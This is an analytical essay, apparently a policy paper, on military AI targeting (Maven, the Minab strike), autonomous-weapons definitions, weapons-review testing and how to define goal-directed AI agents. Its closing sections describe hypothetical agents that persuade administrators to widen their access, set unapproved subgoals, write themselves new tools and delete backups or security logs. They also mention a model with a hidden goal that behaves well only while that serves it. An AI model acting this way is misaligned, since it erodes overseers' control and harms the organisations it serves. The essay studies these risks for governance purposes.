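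In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data to help planners find targets and arrange strikes. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, according to a White House count quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

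A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long people spent on each target. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour per target, and planners can prepare lists before a war. The pace is still a reason to ask how carefully people checked.

On the first morning of the war, 28 February, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early press reports gave a toll of at least 175. By September the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

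The Pentagon's preliminary investigation, as Defense One (2026) described it, found that the school building had once belonged to the military base next door. Someone had fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. There is broad agreement that the intelligence record was out of date, but much less about the role of AI:

- Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Without comparing new satellite images with old ones, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target.
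- Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, listed overreliance on AI among the causes, beside old intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises that report under a headline that goes further than it does.
- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

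These accounts are compatible, because software can put an old entry on a list and a person can approve it after checking it against the same old entry. Such mistakes don't require AI. Crootof (2026) groups Minab with two American strikes, one on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. That seems plausible for Minab, where the record was wrong before any software processed it, but it remains unconfirmed while the Pentagon's review is unpublished.

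People can make these systems more accurate. In 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven has probably improved since then. Object recognition also wasn't the problem at Minab, where a person could have recognised the building correctly and still not known that it had become a school.

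### A person who changes nothing

Two armies could use the same targeting software and missiles against the same enemy. In the first army, the software would send targets straight to the launchers. In the second, a clerk would have to press "approve" for each target and would always do so. Both armies would strike the same objects at nearly the same time. If the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person intervened, only the first army would have one, so only that army would have to observe any limits attached to the definition.

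The GGE's capability test narrows this gap, since the second army's weapon would still meet the definition if it could fire without the clerk. A system like Maven, which passes its proposals to people who arrange the strikes, is much harder to fit within the definition. The exclusion for cases where people "determine" the specific target could help if determining a target means more than agreeing to it, but the paragraph is unclear on this.

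Other wording has the same weakness. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that in March 2026 the United States proposed replacing "human control" in the Geneva draft with "good faith human judgement and care". The officer on the Vincennes who had no reason to doubt his colleagues presumably acted in good faith. Varella also quotes the alleged terms of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which rule out using its AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or policy requires human control. Those terms would not rule out software that recommends targets to a clerk, because it would not be directing weapons independently.

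Governments have a reasonable defence of the narrower definition. An inspector can test whether a weapon can fire without human approval, but can't easily see how carefully an officer considered a target. IHL also still applies in full, so an officer who approves targets without looking breaches the duty to verify them. Both points are right, but they mean that the definition leaves the problem of careless approval entirely to general law.

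### What would make approval count

More training is the usual remedy. After 2003, the US Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and showed them how to question its classifications. In 2017, Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. He doubts training can fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Major General Michael Vane, who ordered a study of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

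A minimum time for each decision would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could be fatal when a ballistic missile is arriving. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took over approval of every Patriot shot, and in Hawley's view the delay effectively removed the system from combat. The risk of delay is a weak objection when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. But an extra hour would not have helped a reviewer at Minab who spent it rereading the old record.

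Requiring officers to record their reasons has a similar limit, because an officer can write "matches the target database", which only repeats what the software has already indicated. The rule would be more useful if officers had to cite independent evidence, such as the date of the latest satellite image and who had examined it. Such evidence apparently existed at Minab. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

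Better interfaces can address some failures. The Vincennes's large displays could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended adding an indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. If the Patriot console had required a separate command to fire, the order to make launchers ready would not have become an order to shoot. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Some targeting experts also want software to compare proposed targets with public maps and send anomalies to a person. This could work well if the software used different data, but it would repeat the error if it relied on the same database. Much of the protection from such checks would come from a second source of information rather than from a human's final approval.

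Armies could also test their reviewers directly by including proposals they know to be wrong in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. That would give an estimate of c, and counting the genuine targets they reject would give r. The estimate of c would probably be too high, since people who know they are in an exercise are likely to look harder than they would at the thousandth target of a real war.

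## Weapons reviews and the test of predictability

Armies also have to test the weapon itself, and the law requires most of them to have its legality checked before using it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that binds that party. The duty covers a drone bought abroad as well as one built at home.

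### Who reviews weapons

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China and Britain. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not. The Pentagon had already ordered its own legal reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and lawyers in each armed service carry them out. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary and a full legal review alongside the senior approvals for autonomous weapons. American reviewers apply the law that binds the United States, so they can disregard a rule in the protocol unless it is also customary law.

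Nobody knows how many parties comply, because Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews or even to disclose that it has a procedure. Outside counts have usually found procedures in about twenty states or fewer. Some of the other states may review weapons without disclosing it, and others probably rely on the seller's review, although the seller may be bound by different treaties.

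The September 2026 elements include legal reviews but apparently don't extend the duty to conduct them to states that didn't already have it. The December 2025 draft had recommended reviews "in addition to" states' legal obligations, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that parties to the protocol already had to conduct them. The chair later changed "should" to "must" and used the protocol's wording. Turkey's delegate refused to accept language from a treaty her country had not joined. Pakistan hasn't joined either, but its delegate supported the wording. On the last day, Turkey made a general reservation about "must" that expressly covered these reviews, according to the United Nations transcript.

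This leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because every state must refrain from using indiscriminate weapons and can hardly know whether a weapon is indiscriminate without checking. For this reason, the ICRC said in its 2006 guide to reviews that the duty to review weapons arguably applies to all states.

### A review of the tank-hunting drone

If a European army bound by the protocol wanted to buy the drone that hunts for T-72s, its lawyers would begin by describing the weapon and how the army normally expects to use it. This is easy for a rifle. The drone's behaviour depends on its surroundings, so the description has to cover the terrain, weather and traffic as well as the software version, camera and match threshold. A drone that distinguishes tanks from tractors on a dry plain in June may fail to do so in snow. If the drone keeps learning in flight, its software will change during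 the first mission and the lawyers' description will no longer match it.

Recent guidance helps most with this step. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) catalogues realistic situations in which forces might use autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. According to UNODA, UNIDIR held four workshops during the September session that took delegates through some of these situations, with questions about humanitarian law for each. A reviewer could use these scenarios to find circumstances that the manufacturer's brochure leaves out.

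The lawyers would then check the treaties that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, chemical weapons and fragments that X-rays can't detect. The drone's ordinary explosive warhead raises no difficulty, but the drone's behaviour might. If it lands beside a road to save its battery and waits for a tank to pass, it begins to resemble a mine, and a CCW protocol regulates mines. If the software learned that tactic during training, the lawyers might not think to check the rules on mines.

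Reviewers next apply two general rules: a weapon must not by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and it must be possible to direct it at a specific military objective. Engineers can check whether a bomb meets the second rule by measuring how far it lands from its aim point. The drone might hit exactly what it aims at and still be indiscriminate, because it aims at the wrong things. Retraining its recognition software could change whether it meets the rule, even if its hardware stayed the same.

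The lawyers therefore need test data for the version that the army will fly. If the data are good enough, the lawyers would probably approve the drone with conditions. They might allow it only in open country without snow, for thirty minutes at a time, with learning switched off. These conditions resemble the limits on use in the Geneva text, but they include figures that come from tests of this particular drone.

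Armies review weapons while buying them, and many are trying to buy faster. A report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, presented to delegates in March 2026, examines how states are changing how they buy military AI so they can adopt it sooner. A review that takes a year is of little use for software that changes every month, but a shorter one leaves less time for testing.

### Four properties of a system

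Delegates in Geneva argued about four properties that a reviewer might look for: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate explained on 2 September why a rule would need all four. People can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to hold anyone accountable. A speaker from Nottingham University offered definitions the next day, and the table adapts them to the drone.

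| Property | What the reviewer asks about the drone | Evidence | In the 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often does it do what it should? | Counts of successes and failures | In the draft of 3 September, not among the reported deletions |
| Predictability | Can people foresee what it will do in given conditions? | Forecasts compared with test results | In the draft of 3 September, then omitted |
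| Traceability | Can investigators reconstruct what it did? | Logs of images, match scores and times | In the draft of 3 September, not among the reported deletions |
| Explainability | Can people understand why it did that? | Analysis of which features led to the match | Removed on 3 September |

A weapon can have some of these properties without the others. If the drone attacks every T-72 on display outside a museum, its behaviour in that setting is predictable but unreliable. If it errs once in a thousand attacks and nobody can tell which attack it will be, it is reliable but partly unpredictable. Its log might show that it gave a tractor a match score of 93 per cent at 14:11, which makes the strike traceable even if no engineer can explain the score. A simple radar-homing weapon's dive at a transmitter is easy to explain but may be hard to trace, because the explosion may destroy the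 only record of the signal.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed "explainable" from the draft on Thursday 3 September and kept the other three terms. Chile, Pakistan, Austria, Peru and Stop Killer Robots regretted this. Other delegations' objections don't explain his choice very well, because they also applied to properties he kept. Russia's delegate didn't know what predictability, traceability or explainability would mean in practice. Israel's delegate was especially worried about "traceable". The United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon.

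The most likely reason is technical. Testers can count failures and engineers can install a recorder, but there is no agreed way to prove that an explanation of a neural network's output is correct. A strict requirement for such explanations might have excluded most modern recognition software. A commander can also use a weapon sensibly without knowing why it works, just as a handler can rely on a sniffer dog.

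The handler, though, has some idea of what distracts the dog. Tests show how often the drone failed in the conditions that someone thought to test, while an explanation may show how it would fail in others. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them would have passed every test that used pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without it. An explanation of which pixels mattered would have exposed the problem. Reviewers therefore have good reason to ask for explanations where engineers can provide them, even if this doesn't justify banning every system that lacks them.

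According to Human Rights Watch, predictability had also been dropped by the time the group adopted its report. It may have survived indirectly. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the preparatory committee a week later that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. People could hardly understand effects that they can't predict. But he had also changed the wording from ensuring that people understand a weapon to ensuring that it "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to guarantee. A weapon might therefore meet the requirement even if its operators didn't understand it, as long as its engineers did.

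### What 300 clean trials establish

Testers can put a number on reliability, but the number is usually worse than it looks. Suppose they fly the drone 300 times against a mixture of tanks and other vehicles, and it never chooses a wrong target. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with the tests at 95 per cent confidence, they set that chance at 5 per cent:

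(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent. A drone at that limit would select a wrong target about 10 times in 1,000 engagements. The tested drone's real rate may be much lower, but the testers can't establish that from 300 trials.

They do catch bad weapons. A drone that hits the wrong object once in thirty attacks has only about one chance in 26,000 of getting through 300 trials without a failure. Proving that a drone is very good takes much longer. To support a limit of 1 failure in 10,000, the testers need

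n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

clean trials. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 30,000. At ten flights a day, the programme would take more than eight years. If the drone failed once along the way, the testers would need about 47,400 trials in all to support the same limit.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers set up 30 different scenes and flew each one ten times. If the software always reacts to the same scene in the same way, the 300 flights test only 30 cases, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

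Conditions in the field must also resemble those in the tests. Trials held only in clear weather can't be used to predict how a weapon will perform in fog. If a drone never fails in clear weather but fails in a tenth of its engagements in fog, and a fifth of its engagements are in fog, it would make about 20 mistakes in 1,000 engagements. That is twice the limit that the tests seemed to establish, even though the arithmetic was correct.

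Even if the drone performs equally well everywhere, the share of its matches that are false depends on the traffic. Suppose it recognises every real T-72 and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for one. In a valley with 5 T-72s and 500 civilian vehicles, it would produce 5 correct matches and an average of 0.5 false ones. Near a town with 5 T-72s and 5,000 civilian vehicles, it would average 5 false matches, so about half its matches would be false. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced much the same problem, since real targets were rare. A reviewer who approves an error rate without specifying the traffic has not limited the share of matches that will be false.

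A computer could run 30,000 simulated flights overnight, but the result would only be an upper limit on failures in the simulator. The delegates' dispute over the word "realistic" therefore mattered. In den Bosch explained that the draft had been changed to limit testing to simulations so that battlefields would not become testing grounds, and that nobody was sure what made a simulation "realistic". According to the UN transcript, one delegation wanted the word restored because realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgment. The United Arab Emirates suggested simulations of performance "under anticipated operational conditions", which is more useful to a tester because it specifies what the simulation has to resemble. Simulated trials can supplement real ones if engineers first check that the drone behaves the same way in both.

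Turkey's delegate objected that absolute predictability is "not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". She was right that no amount of testing could show that a system never fails. Pakistan's delegate was open to a qualifier and replied that nobody was seeking absolute predictability. But "adequately" would let each state choose its own maximum failure rate, and testing for a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000 more trials than testing for 1 in 100.

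### When a change calls for another review

Strictly speaking, 300 trials of version 4 without a failure prove nothing about version 5. But a legal review of every corrected typing error would be excessive, so a rule on modifications needs a threshold. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for a review of changes that "have a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The United Arab Emirates approved of that threshold because it exempted minor changes.

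The American delegate proposed a different test, under which states should review a modification if it could make a lawful weapon unlawful in all circumstances, or "could substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used". Four changes to the drone show how the two tests differ.

| Change to the drone | December draft | American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the recognition software | Review if its choice of targets changes significantly | Review if the change could affect where the drone may lawfully fly |
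| An update removes the operator's confirmation | Review | Probably review |
| Engineers fit a faster battery charger | No review | No review |
| The army sends the unchanged drone to a town | No review, since nobody modified it | No review, for the same reason |

The American test is closer to what matters legally, and Brazil's delegate thought it might offer a way forward. But finding out whether the lawful circumstances have changed requires doing much of a review. The December test is easier to apply first, because an engineer can measure whether a new version chooses different targets. Neither test covers a move from open country to a town, so lawyers have to address that in the conditions they attach to their approval.

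Britain's delegate also criticized the later draft, which called for states to review whether a modification complied with IHL rather than whether the modified weapon could still be used lawfully. Russia wanted to delete the subparagraph because a proper legal review already includes such checks, and the United States could not accept it as drafted. The rule was apparently deleted in the final week, leaving the matter to the protocol, which requires reviews of new weapons but doesn't specify how much change makes a weapon new.

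The size of a change to learned software is a poor guide to its consequences. A few thousand extra training pictures of tanks in snow might improve the drone's performance in winter but make it worse at recognising buses. Armies could screen updates by running the old and new versions on the same recorded images and sending the lawyers any update that changes more than a few decisions. That wouldn't work for a drone that learns during its mission, because every flight produces a new version that nobody can review before the drone uses it. The lawyers could approve such a drone only if engineers had set limits on what learning may change, or tested the whole range of behaviour it could lead to.

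### The weapon and its use

Lawyers have traditionally reviewed a weapon's normal expected use and left particular attacks to commanders. This works for a rifle because a soldier decides whom to shoot. With the T-72 drone, software does part of the soldier's work. If Sari is right that a machine may carry out parts of the duty to verify targets, the reviewer may be the last lawyer who can check how well it does so.

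Some states would keep the old division. The American delegate told the experts that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, and wanted the text to refer to understanding a weapon well enough to use it within the rules on attack. This position has some merit, since no reviewer can foresee every situation a weapon might encounter. But if lawyers only asked whether a weapon could ever be used lawfully, almost anything would pass. A drone that attacks every large metal object could be used lawfully over a stretch of sea where the only such object is an enemy warship. The protocol's phrase "in some or all circumstances" prevents such a lax review by requiring reviewers to identify when using the weapon would be unlawful.

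The organisation Article 36 had another reason to doubt that reviews would be enough. In *Evaluating human control* (2013), it argued that states needed a separate legal duty to ensure human control, so that their reviewers would have to evaluate weapons against it. Without that duty, a lawyer might find that the drone recognises tanks very well and approve it for a month-long hunt across a province. The duty would at least require the lawyer to consider the length of the hunt. It wouldn't set the time limit, which would still have to be based on tests and on how quickly the situation on the ground changes.

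### Software and sensors

Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, but states disagree about how far that extends. A targeting program that ranks a thousand targets a day affects who dies more than most changes to a warhead do. But if it only proposes names or coordinates and destroys nothing itself, a lawyer could call it an intelligence tool, like a map, and leave it out of the review. The US Air Force has had lawyers review cyber capabilities for years, so the procedure can cover software.

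A networked weapon has no fixed boundary, which led Sari to warn in EJIL: Talk! that states might have to review mere sensors. It also means that a reviewer could hardly test every combination of radars, drones and launchers that a brigade might connect.

The reviewer could instead examine the recognition software and the launcher together and specify what data they may accept, such as images above a certain resolution that are less than a minute old. An army could then replace one radar with another without a new review, as long as the new one met the specification. The review could still miss faults that arise only when particular parts interact, so testers would also have to try some complete networks. This seems better than reviewing every radar or none.

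### Reviews that nobody else sees

A defence ministry usually reviews the weapons it wants to buy, keeps the result secret and answers to no outside body about it. The December draft encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. Turkey stated for the record in September that nothing in the final report requires anyone to share source code or training data.

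Secrecy has a justification, since an enemy who knew that the drone fails in fog would wait for fog, and one who had its training pictures could build better decoys. Internal reviews also have some value, because military lawyers can attach conditions and officers have their own reasons to reject a weapon that might attack their own side.

But a ministry's own lawyers may also approve weapons that outsiders would not. In 1988 the US Army's lawyers concluded that using lasers against people would not violate the law of war, even if it blinded them. Seven years later the CCW parties banned lasers designed to blind permanently, and the United States eventually joined the ban. The lawyers may have read the law of 1988 correctly, but their review didn't stop a weapon that most governments soon found unacceptable. Other states could dispute the lawyers' reasoning because the Army had published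 it.

A state could disclose more about an autonomous weapon without helping an enemy much. It could publish its review procedure, the number of independent trials it requires and the highest failure rate it accepts for each class of weapon, while keeping the test images and known weaknesses secret. Other governments couldn't verify the figures, but they could check whether the required number of trials is large enough to support the failure limit. For example, 300 trials are too few to show that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

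## What these tests offer for defining goal-directed AI

Regulators outside the armed forces also need to say when a machine is acting by itself, but they have less evidence to judge by. A drone's search ends in a strike, whereas a software agent (a program that uses an AI model and tools such as a web browser to carry out a task) may take thousands of small steps, none of which looks decisive. Lassiter and Bent found in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that there is no standard definition of an agent. They quote OpenAI's version, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, under which a language model must direct its own process and use of tools. A program that follows a fixed script and consults a model at each step might be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

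### Objectives in European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, doesn't define agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's general definition of an AI system covers them. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that, "for explicit or implicit objectives, infers, from the input it receives" how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions.

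The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the two kinds of objective. Developers encode an explicit objective directly, for example as a quantity for the system to minimise. People may deduce an implicit objective from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and it may come from the training data. European officials can therefore attribute a goal to a machine by watching what it does, a step that paragraph 25 of the Geneva text avoids.

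Requiring an objective does little to narrow the European definition of AI. A spam filter has an objective, and the guidelines count it as an AI system. The word "infers" narrows the definition more, by excluding software that only executes rules written by people. A Phalanx gun might fall outside the European definition for that reason, although it is an autonomous weapon under the American one.

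The Act's preamble more helpfully separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose. In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, while its purpose is to help one department do its work. If the documents are out of date, the assistant could meet its objective and still be useless to the department.

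artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The oversight must also suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Because oversight must be possible during use, a drone without a radio link could hardly comply. The American standard for weapons is less strict, since it lets a commander finish exercising her judgment at launch.

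The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by Verfassungsblog. Part of the justification, given in *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that public international law governs military uses. The Geneva talks are supposed to develop that law.

### Marks, dimensions and levels

Many researchers have given up on a yes-or-no definition and describe agency by degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, proposed four marks that tend to increase it:

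- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

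On this account, a system that can produce a literature review from only a topic has more agency than a search engine, which leaves a person to choose the papers and write the text. Many factory robots are highly autonomous but are not agents, because they affect only the product they are meant to make. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four marks to explain why agents create new risks. When a chatbot causes harm, it is often because someone acted on its output, whereas an agent can hack a website itself.

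Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic shifts no responsibility away from people. The Geneva group took the same position in 2019.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They don't require an agent to have humanlike mental states, but they do require it to pursue at least one goal. Their scale of goal complexity rises from pursuing a single goal fairly directly to being able to generate goals without limit and interpret vague objectives.

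Efficacy depends on how much a system can change and where. An agent that makes substantial changes through human intermediaries scores three out of five, as does one that acts directly on physical objects but has little effect. Targeting software like Maven, which works through people, could therefore score as high as a weapon that fires by itself. An advantage of grading is that it covers such software, which the Geneva definition mostly leaves out.

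Other researchers grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the user's role changes over five levels from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the fourth level the agent asks for approval only in specified cases, such as before a risky action, and at the fifth the user can do little more than watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels for agents that companies build for their own use, with stricter controls at higher levels.

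Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. An agent that could do a whole job alone has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action. Paragraph 25 instead classifies weapons by capability, so a weapon able to fire without approval is autonomous even while its crew keeps it in manual mode. Feng's approach describes everyday use better, but a user may change an agent's level of autonomy by changing a setting. An inspector who wants to know what the agent could do after that change needs paragraph 25's capability test.

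### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance lets people discuss a machine's goals without first proving that it has a mind. They may treat a system as having beliefs and goals if that helps them predict its behaviour. For example, someone who assumes that the T-72 drone wants to destroy enemy tanks can predict most of its strikes, but someone who assumes that it wants to hit anything shaped like a T-72 can also predict its strike on the old tank outside the museum.

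MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. For each level of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have, they work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This keeps them from assuming anything about the mouse except how well it pursues cheese. They then take whichever of these behaviours best predicts the actual mouse and subtract the accuracy of a coin toss:

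(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. No system can score above zero for an outcome its actions can't affect.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for acting, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition because it would change the price if it knew customers had begun to react differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

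Thermostats are harder to classify. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most software that learns by trial and error and then stops learning.

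The T-72 drone isn't an agent by this test either, because it would still dive at tanks if its warhead only sprayed paint. The drone and its engineers together would count as an agent, so the test assigns the goal to a system that includes people, as most lawyers would want. But a weapons treaty that covered only agents in this sense would omit the drone, even though the drone alone selected the tank.

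A language-model agent is a less clear case. If told in plain words that its actions now have different effects, it may well change its plan. But its underlying model has not changed, so a sceptic could call this the old policy responding to a new input. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the earlier method on a related point, because it requires people to label by hand which variables represent a system's mechanisms, and it gives only a yes-or-no answer.

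The table applies the definitions to a thermostat, the drone and an agent that a company tells to cut its bill for cloud computing and storage. Several entries are matters of judgment.

| Definition | Thermostat | T-72 drone | Cloud-cost agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, if people wrote all its rules | Probably, but the military exclusion applies | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues' four marks | Few, and weakly | Acts directly but plans little | Strong on all four |
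| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity | Minimal | Minimal or low | Intermediate or higher |
| Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test | Not by itself | Not by itself | Arguable |
| The choice a person leaves open | When to switch on the heating | Which tank to hit | Which savings to make, and how |

All these methods need evidence, and behaviour can mislead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small language model navigate grid mazes, some of which contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached its goal 98.9 per cent of the time, so an inspector who checked only whether it arrived would have missed that it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs and that three-quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key.

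Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may also fail because it lacks skill rather than a goal. They describe a 2025 measure by Everitt and others that allows for this by comparing an agent's behaviour with its capabilities. A system with a hidden goal is harder to assess, since it might behave well for as long as that served the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity, from which they recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the model's planned moves.

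### An argument from weapons law

None of this work has produced a test of goals that a regulator could simply adopt. The weapons debate suggests a way to manage without one:

1. Weapons law attributes the selection of a target to a machine by what the machine can do, not by its mind or purpose.
2. The machine's share of the selection is the choice that a person's description leaves open.
3. The law limits that share by restricting the scope of an operation and the machine's power to change its own limits.
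4. Governance can therefore define agency by the choices people delegate, without settling whether machines have goals.

Capability is a manageable test for weapons because a weapon can do only a few things. An AI agent with a browser, a payment card and the ability to run code can do so many things that a capability test might cover nearly every agent for nearly every purpose. Regulators could respond by testing the agent as a company has set it up, with its particular tools and permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of an agent built on one model may vary hugely with its environment and tools. For example, a cost-cutting agent that can only read bills can't delete anything. The first premise then holds in most cases, but not if the agent can find a password or write itself a new tool.

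The second premise faces the objection that every description leaves something open. A program that sorts a list may have to choose which of two identical names comes first, and nobody would call it an agent for that. Sari takes selecting to mean choosing between alternatives by some criteria, which the sorting program arguably does. Weapons law avoids absurd results by singling out one choice, that of whom or what to attack. Legislators in other fields would have to name the choices that matter, such as which job applications to reject or which records to delete. They could do this one field at a time, but would end up with several definitions of agency instead of one.

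The third premise is too strong as a statement of existing law. The 2026 elements are not binding, and they omit the limit on engagements and apparently the rule on self-change. This matters less than it seems, because a regulator can adopt a good rule that diplomats rejected.

A worse problem with letting only people change the limits is that a software agent can persuade them to do it. It can give an administrator excellent reasons for wider access, whereas a drone can't talk its commander into a longer search. If the administrator agrees, a human has intervened, as the December draft required, but the agent has in effect widened its own limits. A busy administrator may exercise no more control than the clerk who approves every target.

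The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a definition good enough for weapons is good enough elsewhere. Delegated choice determines which systems a rule covers, but it doesn't help predict how a system will use its freedom, and two agents with identical permissions may act very differently. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes scoring systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, criteria drawn partly from American case law, so that regulators know where to require more oversight. The scoring still needs validation, but there is good reason to want it. The fourth step is therefore right about the scope of a rule, but wrong if it means that regulators can ignore goals altogether.

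### Cutting the cloud bill

Suppose a company pays $200,000 a month for cloud services and tells an agent to cut the bill by 20 per cent, or $40,000. The agent finds five possible savings.

| Measure | Monthly saving |
|---|---|
| Delete disks that no machine is using | $7,000 |
| Rent smaller machines where the present ones are mostly idle | $16,000 |
| Switch off test servers at night | $9,000 |
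| Keep security logs for 7 days instead of 90 | $12,000 |
| Delete the second copy of all backups | $15,000 |

The agent can adopt or skip each of the five measures, and eight of the 32 possible combinations save at least $40,000. The manager's order lets the agent choose among those eight, much as the commander's order let the drone choose among T-72s. The first three measures are fairly harmless, but together they save only $32,000, so all eight combinations involve shortening the logs or deleting backups. The manager has therefore delegated a choice among risks without knowing it. A careful agent would report this and ask the manager how to proceed, but an agent that simply carried out the order would not have made a mistake under the description it received.

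The weapons test works well so far, since an inspector can find the delegated choice by comparing the order with the ways of fulfilling it. But the calculation was possible only because the list had five entries. The agent might find a sixth measure that nobody had thought of, such as moving customer data to a cheaper data centre abroad, which could breach a contract. A commander at least knows that the drone will either attack something or not, while the manager can't list the possible outcomes in advance.

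The agent also takes no single action that corresponds to an engagement. It might change the log setting in one line, and the harm might come two months later, when the security team investigates a break-in and finds only a week of records. A law on "irreversible actions" would cover the deletion of backups but might miss the log change, because anyone can change the setting back, even though doing so wouldn't recover the lost logs.

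The agent also sets itself subgoals. It may need access to another team's system to find out which servers are idle, and it may write to that team's manager to get access. Each step serves the original order, but nobody approved the steps one by one. The agent can also add to its own tools, for example by writing a script that switches off servers every night without its further involvement.

### Which devices carry over

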